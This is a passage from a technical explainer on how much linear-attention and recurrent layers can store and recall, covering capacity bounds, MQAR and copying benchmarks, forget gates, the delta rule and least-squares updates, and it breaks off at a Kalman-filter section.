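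Most of this gap comes from the linear readout. At the threshold $d^2 = 2\,n \ln n$, the best possible matrix returns $n$ choices of $\log_2 n$ bits each. This works out to $1/(2 \ln 2)$, or about 0.72 bits, per number in the matrix, however precisely the hardware stores each number.

### A text of 4,096 random tokens

Eight heads, each with a 128-by-128 state matrix, hold 131,072 numbers, or about 2.1 million bits at 16 bits per number. A random token from a vocabulary of 32,000 words carries 14.97 bits, so a text of 4,096 such tokens takes about 61,000 bits. The state has 34 times as many bits as it needs to store this text, so the copying theorem does not rule out copying it.

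The index of each token in this vocabulary fits into one 16-bit number, so a layer could copy all 4,096 tokens exactly by writing each into an unused cell, which would fill only 3% of the state. A linear-attention layer adds outer products instead. If its eight heads share their keys and store each token under a random key for its position, the estimate for the plain sum gives each token an 86% chance of being read back correctly. The chance that all 4,096 are right is then practically zero, so the layer fails at exact copying even though its state has enough bits.

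Jelassi and colleagues make the same reservation about their own theorem. They note that a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers has room for at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, but that a model may not learn to use this room, so they also ran copying experiments. Training does seem to matter in language models. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) reports that the number of associations linear-attention models retrieve grows roughly in proportion to state size, but that standard language-model training does not reliably develop this ability.

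The state still reaches the theorem's limit eventually, because each additional random token adds 15 bits to what it must store while its size stays fixed. The required storage equals the state's capacity at about 140,000 tokens. At 150,000 tokens, the state is about 148,000 bits too small, and the best possible success rate is $2^{-148{,}000}$. Stacking 24 such layers raises the limit to 3.4 million tokens. Ordinary text is more predictable than random tokens, and the trained parameters can supply the predictable part. If the text carries 4 bits per token, a single layer reaches its limit at about 524,000 tokens.

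### Asking first, or reading twice

All these bounds assume that the text comes before the question and that the model keeps only its state when the text ends. Recall becomes easy if the question comes first. If Bob speaks first, he can send his position among 4,096 entries in 12 bits, and Alice can reply with one bit. Similarly, a recurrent model that reads the question first only needs to remember the key until it reaches the value, although trained Mamba models do not always do even this successfully.

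Putting the question before the text requires knowing the question in advance. Each new question takes another pass over the text, so a saved state can't serve as a reusable summary of a document. This order doesn't help with copying, because a request to copy the text covers every token.

When the question can't come before the text, repeating the text after the question helps, because the model can use the question to select what to keep on the second pass. Giving the text twice with the question only at the end does not remove the bound, because the state must still hold all the values when the question arrives.

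Repeating the text can also help if one part of it determines what matters in another. Suppose a model must check whether a long list and a short list share an item, and the long list comes first. If the model reads the text only once, its state must retain the long list. With a second reading, the state only has to retain the short list, which the model can compare with each item of the long one. Repetition doubles the amount of reading, and lengthens the cache if the model also has attention layers.

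Extra passes over the input give a model more computing time but no more memory. Zhang (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers*, analyses a Transformer that makes T passes over its input and carries only s vectors from one pass to the next, each with d numbers of p bits. A computer can simulate it in memory proportional to $s\,d\,p + \log N + \log T$, where N is the input length and the $\log T$ term is for counting passes. Zhang's limit rests on the standard but unproven assumption that some problems solvable in polynomial time need more memory than any fixed power of log N. If that is true, a loop whose state stays below a fixed power of log N can't solve the hardest polynomial-time problems, even with polynomially many passes. Rereading therefore suits a series of small lookups better than a task that requires keeping many intermediate results at once.

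### Letting the memory grow

These bounds do not apply to a state that grows in proportion to the text. Jelassi and colleagues construct a two-layer Transformer that copies long random texts by finding where the last few tokens occurred before and writing the token that followed. Its parameter count grows only logarithmically with the text length, while its memory for the text grows linearly. They also prove that no model can copy such texts with much less memory, so they call this memory use optimal up to logarithmic factors.

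Those factors can be large in practice. Each full-attention layer of the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 stores 1,024 numbers per token. At 16-bit precision, that is over 16,000 bits for a token that carries about 15 bits in the example above.

Generated text can also serve as a growing memory. Zhang counts a Transformer's reasoning tokens as storage, because later steps can read them again through attention. A purely recurrent model has to compress its output into the same fixed state, so it gains no storage by generating text.

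### Adding some full-attention layers

Hybrid models limit the growing cache to a few layers. The attention in those layers has to cover the whole text, because a sliding window over, say, the last 64 tokens has a fixed-size cache and is still subject to the counting argument.

One full-attention layer is enough to look up a single pair, but two lookups can be harder when the second depends on the first. Eitan, Yehudai and Maron (2026), in *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval*, study a block with one attention layer and any number of recurrent layers. The input lists a function $f_1$ as a table of $N$ entries, then a second function $f_2$ in the same form, then a number $x$, and the block must output $f_1(f_2(x))$. Attention can fetch $f_2(x)$, but the recurrent layers that follow would then have to do the second lookup, with enough of the first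 table held in their states.

Eitan and colleagues prove that a block which is right on every input needs

$$p\,d\,(L_{\text{post}} + 1) \ge c\sqrt{N}$$

where p is the number of bits per activation, d the width, $L_{\text{post}}$ the number of recurrent layers after the attention layer, and c an unspecified constant. This limit is far from binding too. With 16 bits, a width of 2,048 and three recurrent layers after attention, the left side is 131,072. If c is near one, $\sqrt{N}$ reaches that value only for tables with 17 billion entries. The theorem also covers a single block, whereas the smaller Qwen3.5 model has ten full-attention layers and can use a later one for the second lookup.

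### An exact side cache

*A Hippocampus for Linear Attention* (Cui, 2026) keeps the memory bounded but stores a few pairs separately. Its design, HOLA, adds a cache of 64 exact key-value pairs to every Gated DeltaNet layer. The cache keeps the pairs that changed the matrix most when they were written, however long ago they occurred. The delta rule writes $\beta\, k e^\top$, where $e$ is the difference between the new value and the returned one, and $\beta$ is the write strength. For a key of length one, the size of this write is $\beta \|e\|$, which is the score used to rank the pairs.

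HOLA reads the cache with softmax attention, and how sharply it picks out a match depends on the length of the keys and queries. The delta rule needs keys of length one to remain stable. When keys and queries both have length one, a perfectly matching key among 64 gets only about 3.5% of the softmax weight, so the readout is close to an average of all the cached values. Cui therefore rescales the keys and queries to a length of about 11, but only for the cache. If the other keys are perpendicular to the query, the match then gets 99.9% of the weight.

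In a model with 340 million parameters, the caches take about 31 MB, including room for the block of tokens being processed. Peak memory rises from 0.72 to 0.75 GB and is the same at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Perplexity on Wikipedia text falls from 27.32 to 22.92, compared with 26.88 for a Transformer. Cui takes the Transformer result from another paper with a matching training recipe. The model also finds a single planted fact much more reliably than Gated DeltaNet in texts of up to 32,000 tokens, 16 times the training length.

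Exact storage uses a lot of memory per pair. In this model, 64 pairs take up 131,072 numbers per layer, as many as the eight matrices in the copying example. By the estimate for the plain sum, the same amount of memory could hold about 6,300 pairs in superposition and still give the right choice from a 32,000-word vocabulary half the time.

The cache also has to select its pairs before the question arrives. This is easier when a fact is planted in otherwise predictable text, because the fact should produce an unusually large write. In a list of several hundred random pairs, the scores may differ little, and most pairs will remain only in the matrix.

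## Measuring capacity with recall and copying tests

The estimates and limits so far describe how much a state could hold. To measure how much a trained layer actually holds, researchers train small models on artificial tasks in which every answer depends on earlier input. A high score shows that the state can hold as many pairs as the task requires, but a low score can mean either that the state is too small or that the layer hasn't learned to use it well.

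### The MQAR test

*Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) introduced MQAR because older recall tests no longer predicted performance on real text. Some recurrent and convolutional models solved those tests perfectly but predicted text less well than attention models. On average, 82% of that gap came from tokens that completed a rare two-token sequence seen earlier in the same text, though these were only 6.4% of the data.

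The older tests had one query per sequence, at a fixed position, and a vocabulary of fewer than 50 tokens. When there are fewer tokens than key dimensions, the keys can all be perpendicular to one another, which eliminates crosstalk. MQAR uses several queries per sequence, at varying positions, and a vocabulary larger than the model's width.

Here is a short sequence with three pairs. Letters are keys, digits are values, and 0 is padding:

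```
input:   c 7 f 2 a 9 0 0 f 0 0 a 0 0 0 0 c 0
answer:  - - - - - - - - 2 - - 9 - - - - 7 -
```

The model reads the input from left to right and has to output a key's stored value whenever that key appears again. The score counts only these predictions. Each sequence uses a new random pairing of keys and values, so the model can't memorise the answers during training.

A single layer can solve this task if a short convolution joins each key to its value. Without the convolution, a model usually needs one layer to join them and another to look them up.

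### Settings that change an MQAR score

Measured capacity depends on vocabulary size, which sets the number of candidate values, V. For a state with 1,024 numbers, recall accuracy should be 50% at about 62 pairs when there are 4,096 possible values, and at about 106 pairs when there are only 128. Two papers that use different vocabularies can therefore report different pair counts for the same layer.

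Tests also differ in their padding. A single padding symbol is easier to ignore than the random tokens that produced accidental pairs in the Mamba tests, because the layer can learn to write almost nothing to the state for that symbol.

In most MQAR tests, the state keeps changing during the questions. If a sequence has 64 pairs followed by 256 tokens of questions and padding, a forget gate of 0.99 leaves less than 8% of each pair by the end. A question also repeats a key with padding after it, so a layer that keeps writing may store the padding under that key. Freezing the state once the list ends removes both effects, so the test measures only what the layer has stored.

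The learning rate and the random seed can affect the results as much as the size of the state. Zhang trained gated linear-attention models with five seeds each and recorded the smallest key dimension that reached 90% accuracy. For 24 pairs, it ranged from 32 to 128 across seeds. The median was 8 for 8 pairs and 64 for 24 pairs, so three times as many pairs needed eight times the state. By the crosstalk estimate, three times the state should have been enough, which suggests that longer lists were also harder to learn.

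Researchers then have to choose which runs to report. *Memory by Design* (2026) uses the Zoology generator with 8,192 tokens and up to 64 pairs, and one learning rate for nearly all models at every width. It stops training at 99% accuracy and keeps the best checkpoint of each run. Like the best-of-several results for Mamba, these scores show what a layer can hold, and an ordinary run may do worse. Papers that report both the best and the mean let readers see the gap between them.

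### Copying tests

A copying test has no separate keys. The layer can instead store each token under the few tokens before it, and use the latest tokens of the copy to look up the next one.

Copying by looking up the preceding tokens works only if those tokens occur at just one place in the text. In 4,096 random tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, any given token has a 12% chance of also occurring elsewhere, so a single preceding token is not always enough. Jelassi and colleagues tested Transformers on strings with repeated passages and found that copying fails once the repeated passage is too long.

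A model's score on a copying test depends heavily on how the test treats errors. When the model generates freely, one wrong token can throw off the rest of the copy. Under teacher forcing, the test feeds in the correct previous tokens whatever the model predicted, so each prediction is a separate lookup. Scoring whole strings is stricter than scoring individual tokens. A model that gets 99% of its tokens right, with independent errors, copies only about 5% of 300-token strings perfectly.

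Tests that use ordinary text, unlike those that use random tokens, need an extra control because a model can guess some words without having read the source. In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto ran their text-copying models without the source and still measured 8.1% and 11.9% accuracy for two model sizes.

### Early results

In 2021, Schlag and colleagues tested linear attention with 64-dimensional keys on a synthetic retrieval task. Errors began at about 60 pairs, close to 64, the most keys that can be mutually perpendicular in that space. A top-1 score would hardly have shown this limit, because the plain-sum estimate predicts almost no wrong choices at 60 pairs for a 64-by-64 state with 4,096 candidates.

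Jelassi and colleagues trained a Transformer and a Mamba model, each with about 160 million parameters, to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. Mamba needed about 100 times as many examples as the Transformer to learn the task. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, with 40 million parameters did not learn to copy strings of this length.

They also trained models on strings of up to 50 letters and tested them on strings of up to 1,000. Mamba's accuracy dropped to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded the training length, while the Transformer's declined slowly. Limited storage can't explain Mamba's drop, since a model of the same kind and size learned to copy much longer strings when its training included them. Three hundred random letters contain only about 1,410 bits, which fit into 89 numbers of 16 bits each.

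In the phone-book test, Jelassi and colleagues gave pretrained models a list of names and numbers and a single worked example, then asked for one person's number. Pythia, a family of Transformers, did much better than Mamba at every model size, although Mamba predicts ordinary text better. The gap therefore also exists in language models, but neither family was trained for lookups, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the size of the state.

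### Single layers retrieve about M/32 pairs

Lindqvist and Orvieto measured capacity more directly by training single layers on MQAR for much longer. They used 8,192 tokens, half of them keys and half values, and made each sequence six times as long as its number of pairs. Each model trained on 12.8 million sequences. The basic model had a width of 64 and four heads with 16-by-16 states, so M was 1,024.

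The experiment compared softmax attention with six kinds of recurrent layer: plain linear attention, GLA with one forget gate per head, GLA with a forget gate for each row of the state, DeltaNet (the delta rule without a forget gate), Gated DeltaNet and KDA. Softmax attention solved every setting. The recurrent layers all approached about 32 correct pairs, but those with forget gates learned more slowly. Plain linear attention and DeltaNet did best, especially on the longer lists.

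The researchers then tested these two layers with M at 256, 1,024 and 4,096, scaling the number of pairs in proportion to M. Both layers retrieved about M/32 pairs at every size. Accuracy fell smoothly as the lists grew, as expected if crosstalk causes the errors.

Lindqvist and Orvieto kept the state size M fixed and varied almost everything else in the plain linear-attention layer, to separate the effect of state size from that of model size. Widths ranged from 32 to 512, parameter counts from 0.27 to 4.4 million, the number of heads from 1 to 16, and key lengths from a quarter of the value length to four times it. Most versions had a capacity close to M/32. The largest deviations came from narrow models with the largest state and from some layouts with few heads and very unequal key and value lengths.

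With a vocabulary of 32,768, linear attention retrieved about M/36 pairs. Lindqvist and Orvieto used this ratio to predict that one layer with the same state size as their language models, 131,072 numbers, would retrieve roughly 3,600 pairs. They trained such layers on gradually longer lists, up to 4,096 pairs in a context of 16,000 tokens. DeltaNet retrieved 3,442 of the 4,096 pairs (84.0%), and plain linear attention retrieved 3,018 (73.7%).

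### Comparing M/32 with the recall law

The figure M/32 is a count of correct answers, which is different from the number of pairs in the list. The models in the head-layout experiment read M/16 pairs and got about half of them right. The simple recall law gives a probability of success for each list length, and multiplying the two gives the expected number of correct answers:

$$n_{\text{correct}} = n\,\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{M}{n}} - \sqrt{2\ln V}\right)$$

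With 4,096 possible values, $\sqrt{2 \ln V}$ is 4.08. For a list of M/16 pairs, $\sqrt{M/n}$ is 4, so the law predicts an accuracy of Φ(−0.08), or 47%. The same calculation for other lists gives:

| Pairs in the list | Predicted accuracy | Predicted correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| M/32 | 94% | M/34 |
| M/24 | 79% | M/30 |
| M/16 | 47% | M/34 |
| M/8 | 11% | M/76 |

Between M/32 and M/16 pairs, the number of correct answers hardly changes, because accuracy falls by nearly the same factor as the list grows. One ratio can therefore summarise results from lists of different lengths in this range, but it doesn't extend to much longer lists, where the law predicts that the number of correct answers falls.

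The law also fits the effect of vocabulary. If half of the 32,768 tokens are values, the highest predicted count drops from M/30 to M/34, close to the measured drop from M/32 to M/36. For the largest test, with 4,096 pairs and 16,000 values, the law predicts about 3,670 correct answers. DeltaNet comes within 6% of that number, and linear attention falls 18% short.

The match is closer than the law's assumptions justify. The law describes a plain sum of random vectors, but the trained layers learn their keys and values, normalise the readout and multiply it by an output gate. DeltaNet doesn't store a plain sum. The law also includes only the n pairs as writes, although the layer processes six tokens per pair and can write at each one.

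The two corrections to the plain-sum estimate also make the fit worse. For lists of M/16 pairs in a four-head layer, the uncorrected estimate predicts 47% accuracy at every size. With the corrections, it predicts 40%, 53% and 60% for M of 256, 1,024 and 4,096. The measured ratio implies about 50% at all three sizes. The experiments therefore support the dependence on M and V much better than they support the exact constant.

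### Copying 4,096 random tokens

Lindqvist and Orvieto also trained single layers to copy random tokens. They used teacher forcing and froze the state after the copy marker, so its contents could not fade or change while the layers answered. With 4,096 possible tokens and texts of M/32 to M/16 tokens, the layers copied about M/30 tokens correctly. All six kinds of layer stayed within about 6% of plain linear attention.

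Larger differences appeared when the researchers increased M to 131,072 and the vocabulary to 32,000. The table gives their results for texts of 4,096 tokens. Its last two columns come from a follow-up analysis of the layers with forget gates:

| Layer | Forget gate | Accuracy | Correct tokens | Rows that lose half their content within one token | Accuracy with the gate fixed at 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
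| Linear attention | none | 91.4% | 3,743 | – | – |
| DeltaNet | none | 90.4% | 3,701 | – | – |
| Gated DeltaNet | one per head | 88.0% | 3,605 | 0% | 88.0% |
| GLA, gate per head | one per head | 83.7% | 3,428 | 0% | 83.7% |
| GLA, gate per row | one per row | 66.8% | 2,738 | 30.7% | 58.4% |
| KDA | one per row | 48.5% | 1,988 | 43.7% | 0.4% |

The plain-sum estimate for this state and text was 86%, so linear attention does slightly better than predicted. It also copies 725 more tokens than it retrieved pairs in the large MQAR test, with the same state size and number of items, so storage probably did not limit its MQAR result. The MQAR layer had about four times as many tokens to read and had to learn which of them to store.

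### What the forget gates cost

To explain the low scores of KDA and row-gated GLA, Lindqvist and Orvieto computed how long each row of the state keeps its content. For a text of L tokens, the half-life of a row is

$$\tau_{1/2} = \frac{\ln(1/2)}{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \ln \alpha_t}$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the row's gate at token t. The rows fell into two groups with almost nothing in between. In KDA, 43.7% had a half-life below one token, and a typical row in this group kept only a hundred-millionth of its content at each step. Nearly all the other rows kept at least 95.8% over the whole text. An average KDA head thus had about 72 useful rows out of 128, and a row-gated GLA head about 89.

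The missing rows can account for most of the loss. Counting only the long-lasting rows in the recall law lowers the predicted accuracy from 86% to 56% for row-gated GLA and to 38% for KDA. Measured accuracy is somewhat higher than predicted, at 66.8% and 48.5%, as it is for linear attention.

KDA with every gate at 1 is exactly DeltaNet, so its state can hold at least as much as DeltaNet's, and its low score must come from training. Lindqvist and Orvieto likewise conclude that these layers failed to learn to retain information for long. Setting the gates to 1 after training does not repair them, because the other weights have adapted to state rows that the gates erase immediately. In KDA, this change reduces accuracy almost to zero.

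Gates can also lower accuracy without making a layer forget anything. The GLA layer with one gate per head had half-lives of at least 10,000 tokens, and fixing its gate at 1 left the accuracy unchanged. The layer still scored almost eight points below plain linear attention, so the gate seems to have made training harder. The analysis covers one trained model of each kind, and another seed or learning rate might give different gaps.

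### A DeltaNet that fails at 24 pairs

Pandey and Singh (2026), in *Variational Linear Attention*, report a very different result for DeltaNet, whose accuracy in their MQAR test falls to about 1% at 24 pairs, close to random guessing among 128 tokens. Their layer, VLA, answers every query correctly. They conclude that DeltaNet's gate can't protect old pairs from new writes.

The state was far from full. Their models have two layers, each with four heads and 32-by-32 states, so M is 4,096. With 24 pairs and at most 128 candidate values, the recall law predicts almost no errors. Lindqvist and Orvieto's DeltaNet retrieved about 32 pairs with a state a quarter of that size, even though there were 4,096 possible values.

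Softmax attention stores every token separately, but it also failed in Pandey and Singh's test, scoring 26% at 4 pairs, 15% at 8 and 8% at 24. It gets everything right on the usual MQAR settings, according to *Rodimus* (2024), and Zhang measured at least 99.9% in every setting of a similar test. The 26% and 15% are close to 1/4 and 1/8, the scores a model would get by outputting any value from the list regardless of the key.

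Pandey and Singh used one learning rate and trained for 1,000 to 3,000 steps of 64 sequences, or at most 192,000 sequences. Lindqvist and Orvieto used at least 67 times as many. Even VLA, in a run of 2,000 steps with 24 pairs, was at 2% after 400 steps and reached 99% only after 1,800. The layers also have no short convolution, so the models first have to learn to join each key to its value.

DeltaNet's scores vary too much to reflect a fixed capacity. Pandey and Singh report 97%, 73%, 10% and about 1% in four experiments that all use 8 pairs and the same state size.

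There is also a problem with the baseline itself. The delta rule uses the write strength β to scale the correction that it adds:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\, k_t (v_t - S_{t-1}^\top k_t)^\top$$

In Pandey and Singh's version, β shrinks the whole old state instead:

$$S_t = \beta_t S_{t-1} + k_t (v_t - S_{t-1}^\top k_t)^\top$$

That makes β a forget gate. If β were 0.5, less than a ten-millionth of the old state would remain after 24 tokens, and training would get almost no signal from the early pairs. The collapse is therefore weak evidence about DeltaNet, which has no such gate.

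Pandey and Singh defend their comparison by noting that all four models learned a copying task within about 150 steps. This shows that the code can train models, but copying a text of fixed length may not require matching keys in shuffled order, as MQAR does. The softmax result is the better control because it comes from MQAR itself.

The evidence for VLA's apparent limit has the same weakness. VLA's accuracy drops to 62% at 32 pairs and 4% at 48, which Pandey and Singh attribute to the 32-dimensional keys. But softmax attention, which has no such limit, also scores 4% at 48 pairs, and the recall law would still allow nearly perfect top-1 recall at that size. These runs used one seed and only 1,000 steps, so insufficient training is the more likely explanation for both models' low accuracy.

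### Signs that a test measured optimisation

Several patterns in these experiments suggest that a low score comes from training rather than from a lack of storage:

- Softmax attention fails at the same settings, even though it keeps every pair.
- Accuracy is close to 1/n, because the model has learned which values are in the list but not which key each belongs to.
- Some seeds succeed almost completely and others fail, with few results in between. Zhang saw this near the smallest workable state sizes.
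- The score changes a great deal with the learning rate, the number of steps or the order of the training examples, while M and n stay the same.
- Accuracy is still rising when training stops.
- A larger state does worse than a smaller one. In a separate test by Zhang, in which models had to follow several chains of pointers at once, the models with the most memory slots ranged from near failure to near-perfect accuracy.
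- The model fails just beyond the lengths it saw in training, while a model of the same size trained on longer inputs succeeds.
- A layer does worse than a simpler layer that it could imitate exactly, as KDA does in the copying test.

Limited storage is a more likely explanation when accuracy declines smoothly as n grows, the number of correct answers grows in proportion to M, and longer training makes little difference. Linear attention and DeltaNet show the first two patterns at M of 256 to 4,096.

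## Replacing an old value with the delta rule

In the recall tests so far, each key kept the same value throughout a text. Ordinary text often changes a value: a meeting moves from Tuesday to Friday, or a program assigns a new number to an old variable. A layer that simply adds pairs to its state then holds both values under one key:

$$S = k v_1^\top + k v_2^\top = k\,(v_1 + v_2)^\top$$

If k has length one, reading with k returns $v_1 + v_2$. The sum is the same in either order, so the state doesn't record which value came last. A model can recover the order only if the keys or values contain information about position.

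A forget gate weakens the old value, but it also weakens every other pair. Schlag and colleagues consider a gated rule that multiplies the whole state by 1 − β and then adds $\beta k v^\top$. Reading with the rewritten key returns $(1-\beta) v_1 + \beta v_2$, which replaces the old value $v_1$ with the new value $v_2$ as desired. But a pair stored under a perpendicular key also shrinks to 1 − β of its strength, and is erased completely when β = 1.

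### One gradient step on the readout error

The delta rule, which Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published in 1960, changes only what the state returns along the current key. It starts from the squared difference between the current readout and the new value:

$$\ell(S) = \tfrac{1}{2} \big\| S^\top k - v \big\|^2$$

The gradient of this error with respect to S is $k\,(S^\top k - v)^\top$. Subtracting β times the gradient from the old state gives

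$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta k\,(v - S_{t-1}^\top k)^\top = (I - \beta k k^\top)\, S_{t-1} + \beta k v^\top$$

so one application of the delta rule is one gradient step, as Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026) note in *Gated DeltaNet-2*. The layer applies this formula at every token, and the trained weights of the network stay fixed.

For a key of length one, the readout after the write is

$$S_t^\top k = (1 - \beta)\, S_{t-1}^\top k + \beta v$$

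If the state returned $v_1$ for the key $k$ before the update, it now returns $(1-\beta) v_1 + \beta v_2$. With $\beta = 1$, the new value completely replaces the old one. A query perpendicular to $k$ gets the same readout as before, because the state changes only along $k$.

For other key lengths, the factor 1 − β becomes $1 - \beta \|k\|^2$. A key of length 2 with β = 1 gives a factor of −3, so each further write under that key would triple the size of the error. Layers that use the delta rule therefore normalise their keys.

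### Overlapping keys

Take the tilted keys from the two-by-two example, $k_1 = (1, 0)$ and $k_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, with the values $v_1 = (2, 1)$ and $v_2 = (-1, 2)$, and set β = 1. After the first write, reading with $k_2$ returns $0.6\,v_1 = (1.2, 0.6)$. The second write adds only the difference between $v_2$ and this readout, which is (−2.2, 1.4), and the state becomes

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 0.68 & 1.84 \\ -1.76 & 1.12 \end{pmatrix}$$

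Reading with $k_2$ returns (−1, 2), which is exactly $v_2$. Reading with $k_1$ returns (0.68, 1.84), or $0.64\,v_1 + 0.6\,v_2$. The second write subtracted $0.6\,v_1$ along $k_2$. Because $k_1$ overlaps $k_2$ by 0.6, this removed $0.36\,v_1$ from the value read with $k_1$.

Under the plain sum, each pair's right value scores 5 and the wrong one scores 3. Under the delta rule, the right and wrong values score 5 and 0 for the newer pair, and 3.2 and 3 for the older one. The rule removes crosstalk from the newest pair but makes an older pair's right value harder to distinguish from the wrong one. The weight of $v_1$ also depends on a key that came after it, which makes it harder to work out how much each earlier token contributed to a readout.

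If the two keys overlap by $c$, reading with $k_1$ returns $(1 - c^2)\,v_1 + c\,v_2$. When the values are equally long and perpendicular, the wrong value, $v_2$, contributes more to the result than $v_1$ once $c$ exceeds 0.618. With a plain sum of the same two pairs, $v_1$ contributes more at any overlap below 1.

In a long list of random keys, these small losses add up. Each later write multiplies the average weight of an old value by $1 - \beta/d_k$, so with 64-dimensional keys and β = 1, only 37% remains after 64 more writes. The total power of the readout stays near 1, and the rest is crosstalk. By the same Gaussian estimate as before, reading a 64-by-64 state identifies the correct value among 4,096 candidates half the time for pairs about 50 writes old. With the plain sum, accuracy is 50% for a list of 246 pairs.

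A smaller β avoids most of this loss. With β = 0.1, an old value keeps 68% of its strength after 246 further writes, and the rule behaves much like plain addition. This may explain why trained DeltaNet layers retrieve about as many random pairs as plain linear attention does. But weak writes replace old values poorly. If a layer writes $v_1$ and then $v_2$ under the same key with β = 0.1, reading that key returns $0.09\,v_1 + 0.1\,v_2$, which barely favours the new value.

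A layer that both retains long lists and updates old values therefore needs a β that varies from token to token. DeltaNet computes β from the current token's representation. Schlag and colleagues note that, in every layer after the first, this representation can contain information about the earlier text. This means a later layer can learn to raise β when the text corrects an earlier statement.

### Tests with reassigned keys

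Schlag and colleagues tested replacement with sequences of 40 pairs, picked at random from 20 keys and 20 values. A typical sequence contains about 17 different keys, several of which appear more than once. After the last pair, the layer gets one of the keys and must return the value most recently paired with it. The number of keys is well within the layer's capacity, so the test measures updating instead of storage.

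Plain addition could not learn the task in this setup, because each key vector depends only on the key and its value, so the final state is the same whatever the order of the pairs. The delta rule learned the task better than plain addition and two versions of an earlier update rule from the same group. It still did better than all three when the number of keys varied from 20 to 200.

The delta rule also improved language models trained on Wikipedia articles. In models with about 40 million parameters, replacing addition with the delta rule lowered perplexity from 38.3 to 35.5, compared with 34.1 for a Transformer. In models with 90 million parameters, it lowered perplexity from 33.0 to 31.5, compared with 29.6 for a Transformer.

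The difference was much larger when the state carried over from one text segment to the next. The delta-rule model then reached a perplexity of 29.4, while the additive model's rose above 260. A Transformer-XL, which caches earlier segments, needed about eight times as much memory to reach 30.1. These experiments used no forget gate, so they don't show how much the delta rule adds to a layer that already has one.

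### When the new key only resembles the old one

In the test by Schlag and colleagues, the same symbol marks both the old and the new value. But a language model has to produce its keys from different sentences, such as "the meeting is on Tuesday" and "they moved it to Friday", and those keys may not match well. In *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers*, Hu (2026) used a simulation without any trained model to measure how much a mismatch matters.

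Each trial stores an old value and then a new one under two noisy copies of the same 128-dimensional key, with β = 1, and reads with the clean key. The score is the readout's cosine similarity to the new value minus its similarity to the old one, averaged over 1,000 trials. Plain addition stays within 0.001 of zero at every noise level. In the table, the noise level is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate, and the cosines follow from it:

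| Key noise | Typical cosine between the two noisy keys | Advantage of the new value under the delta rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.999 |
| 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.949 |
| 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.738 |
| 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.384 |
| 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.128 |

Over 128 coordinates, a noise level of 0.20 adds a vector more than twice as long as the key, so the two writes use nearly unrelated keys. The delta rule replaces an old value only as far as the new key matches the old one. If their cosine is $c$, the second write removes a fraction $c$ of the old value, and the readout is proportional to $(1-c)\,v_{\text{old}} + v_{\text{new}}$. The resulting advantage, $c/\sqrt{1+(1-c)^2}$, matches all five measurements to within 0.003.

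Hu also calculates the effect of repeating each statement. After r writes of the old value and then r writes of the new one under an identical key, the readout is $(1-q)(q\,v_{\text{old}} + v_{\text{new}})$, with $q = (1-\beta)^r$. If the values are perpendicular, the new value's advantage is $(1-q)/\sqrt{1+q^2}$. With β = 0.04, reaching an advantage of 0.5 takes 20 repetitions of each statement.

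### Error correction in trained layers

Hu mainly studies test-time-training (TTT) layers, which treat the state as the weights of a small model and update it by gradient steps while processing the input. The small model is a matrix in TTT-Linear, as in DeltaNet, and a neural network in TTT-MLP. Both use a squared error, so they may correct old values as the delta rule does.

However, they normalise the readout before comparing it with the target. Normalisation fixes the readout's length, so making the readout shorter can't reduce the error. In the delta rule, the part of the gradient that comes from the layer's own prediction subtracts the old value. At the start of training, normalisation cancels almost all of this part. It can reappear once training makes the normalisation's scale factors unequal or its offsets nonzero.

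In three released models, the prediction's part of the gradient was on average 25% to 32% as long as the full gradient. Hu then removed this part from the gradient in two TTT-Linear models as they processed *War and Peace*. In the model with 760 million parameters, perplexity rose from 12.77 to 13.15, or to 13.13 when the remaining gradient was rescaled to the original length. Stopping all updates to the state raised perplexity to 54.18. Results were similar for the 1.3-billion-parameter model.

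These models therefore rely heavily on updating their state, but only slightly on the explicit prediction term. They may still be able to replace old values, because the rest of the gradient depends on the current state through the normalisation and so may correct some errors. Testing on a novel also rarely shows whether a model retains the latest of several conflicting statements, and Hu calls for a direct test of this.

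### The least-squares solution

The delta rule doesn't raise the limit for exact recall above $d_k$ linearly independent keys, and one pass can leave errors even below that limit. For the two tilted keys, some matrix returns both values exactly, but the delta rule returned $0.64\,v_1 + 0.6\,v_2$ for the first key instead of $v_1$.

A second pass over the same two pairs would improve this readout to $0.87\,v_1 + 0.22\,v_2$. Each further pass multiplies the remaining error by 0.36, the square of the overlap. Nearly parallel keys need many passes, but a recurrent layer normally processes the text only once.

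Wang, Shi and Fox (2025), in *Test-time regression*, describe storing pairs as a weighted regression problem, in which the layer looks for a map from keys to values that minimises

$$\frac{1}{2} \sum_{i \le t} \gamma_i\, \big\| v_i - S^\top k_i \big\|^2$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the importance of pair i. If the error reaches zero, every key returns its value exactly. When the sum of $\gamma_i k_i k_i^\top$ is invertible, the minimum is at

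$$S = \Big( \sum_i \gamma_i k_i k_i^\top \Big)^{-1} \sum_i \gamma_i k_i v_i^\top$$

With equal weights, linear attention computes only the second factor. Wang and colleagues argue that it underperforms because it leaves out the first factor, which would correct for correlations between keys. For the two tilted keys, multiplying the plain sum by the inverse gives a matrix with rows (2, 1) and (−2.75, 1.75), which returns both values exactly.

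Fitting every pair exactly and replacing old values are different goals. If one key has two values with equal weights, the least-squares answer is their average, so replacing the old value requires larger weights for recent pairs. With more than $d_k$ keys, the least-squares matrix minimises the total squared error, which may not maximise the number of correct choices.

### Tracking uncertainty with a Kalman filter

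The Kalman filter, a 1960 method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements, can reach the least-squares solution in one pass. Bui, Huang and Ying (2026), in *Kalman Delta Networks*, apply it to the state of a recurrent layer. They treat the state as an estimate of an unknown map from keys to values, and each new pair as a noisy measurement of that map. The filter also keeps a $d_k$-by-$d_k$ matrix P that describes how uncertain the estimate is in each key direction. It writes a pair as

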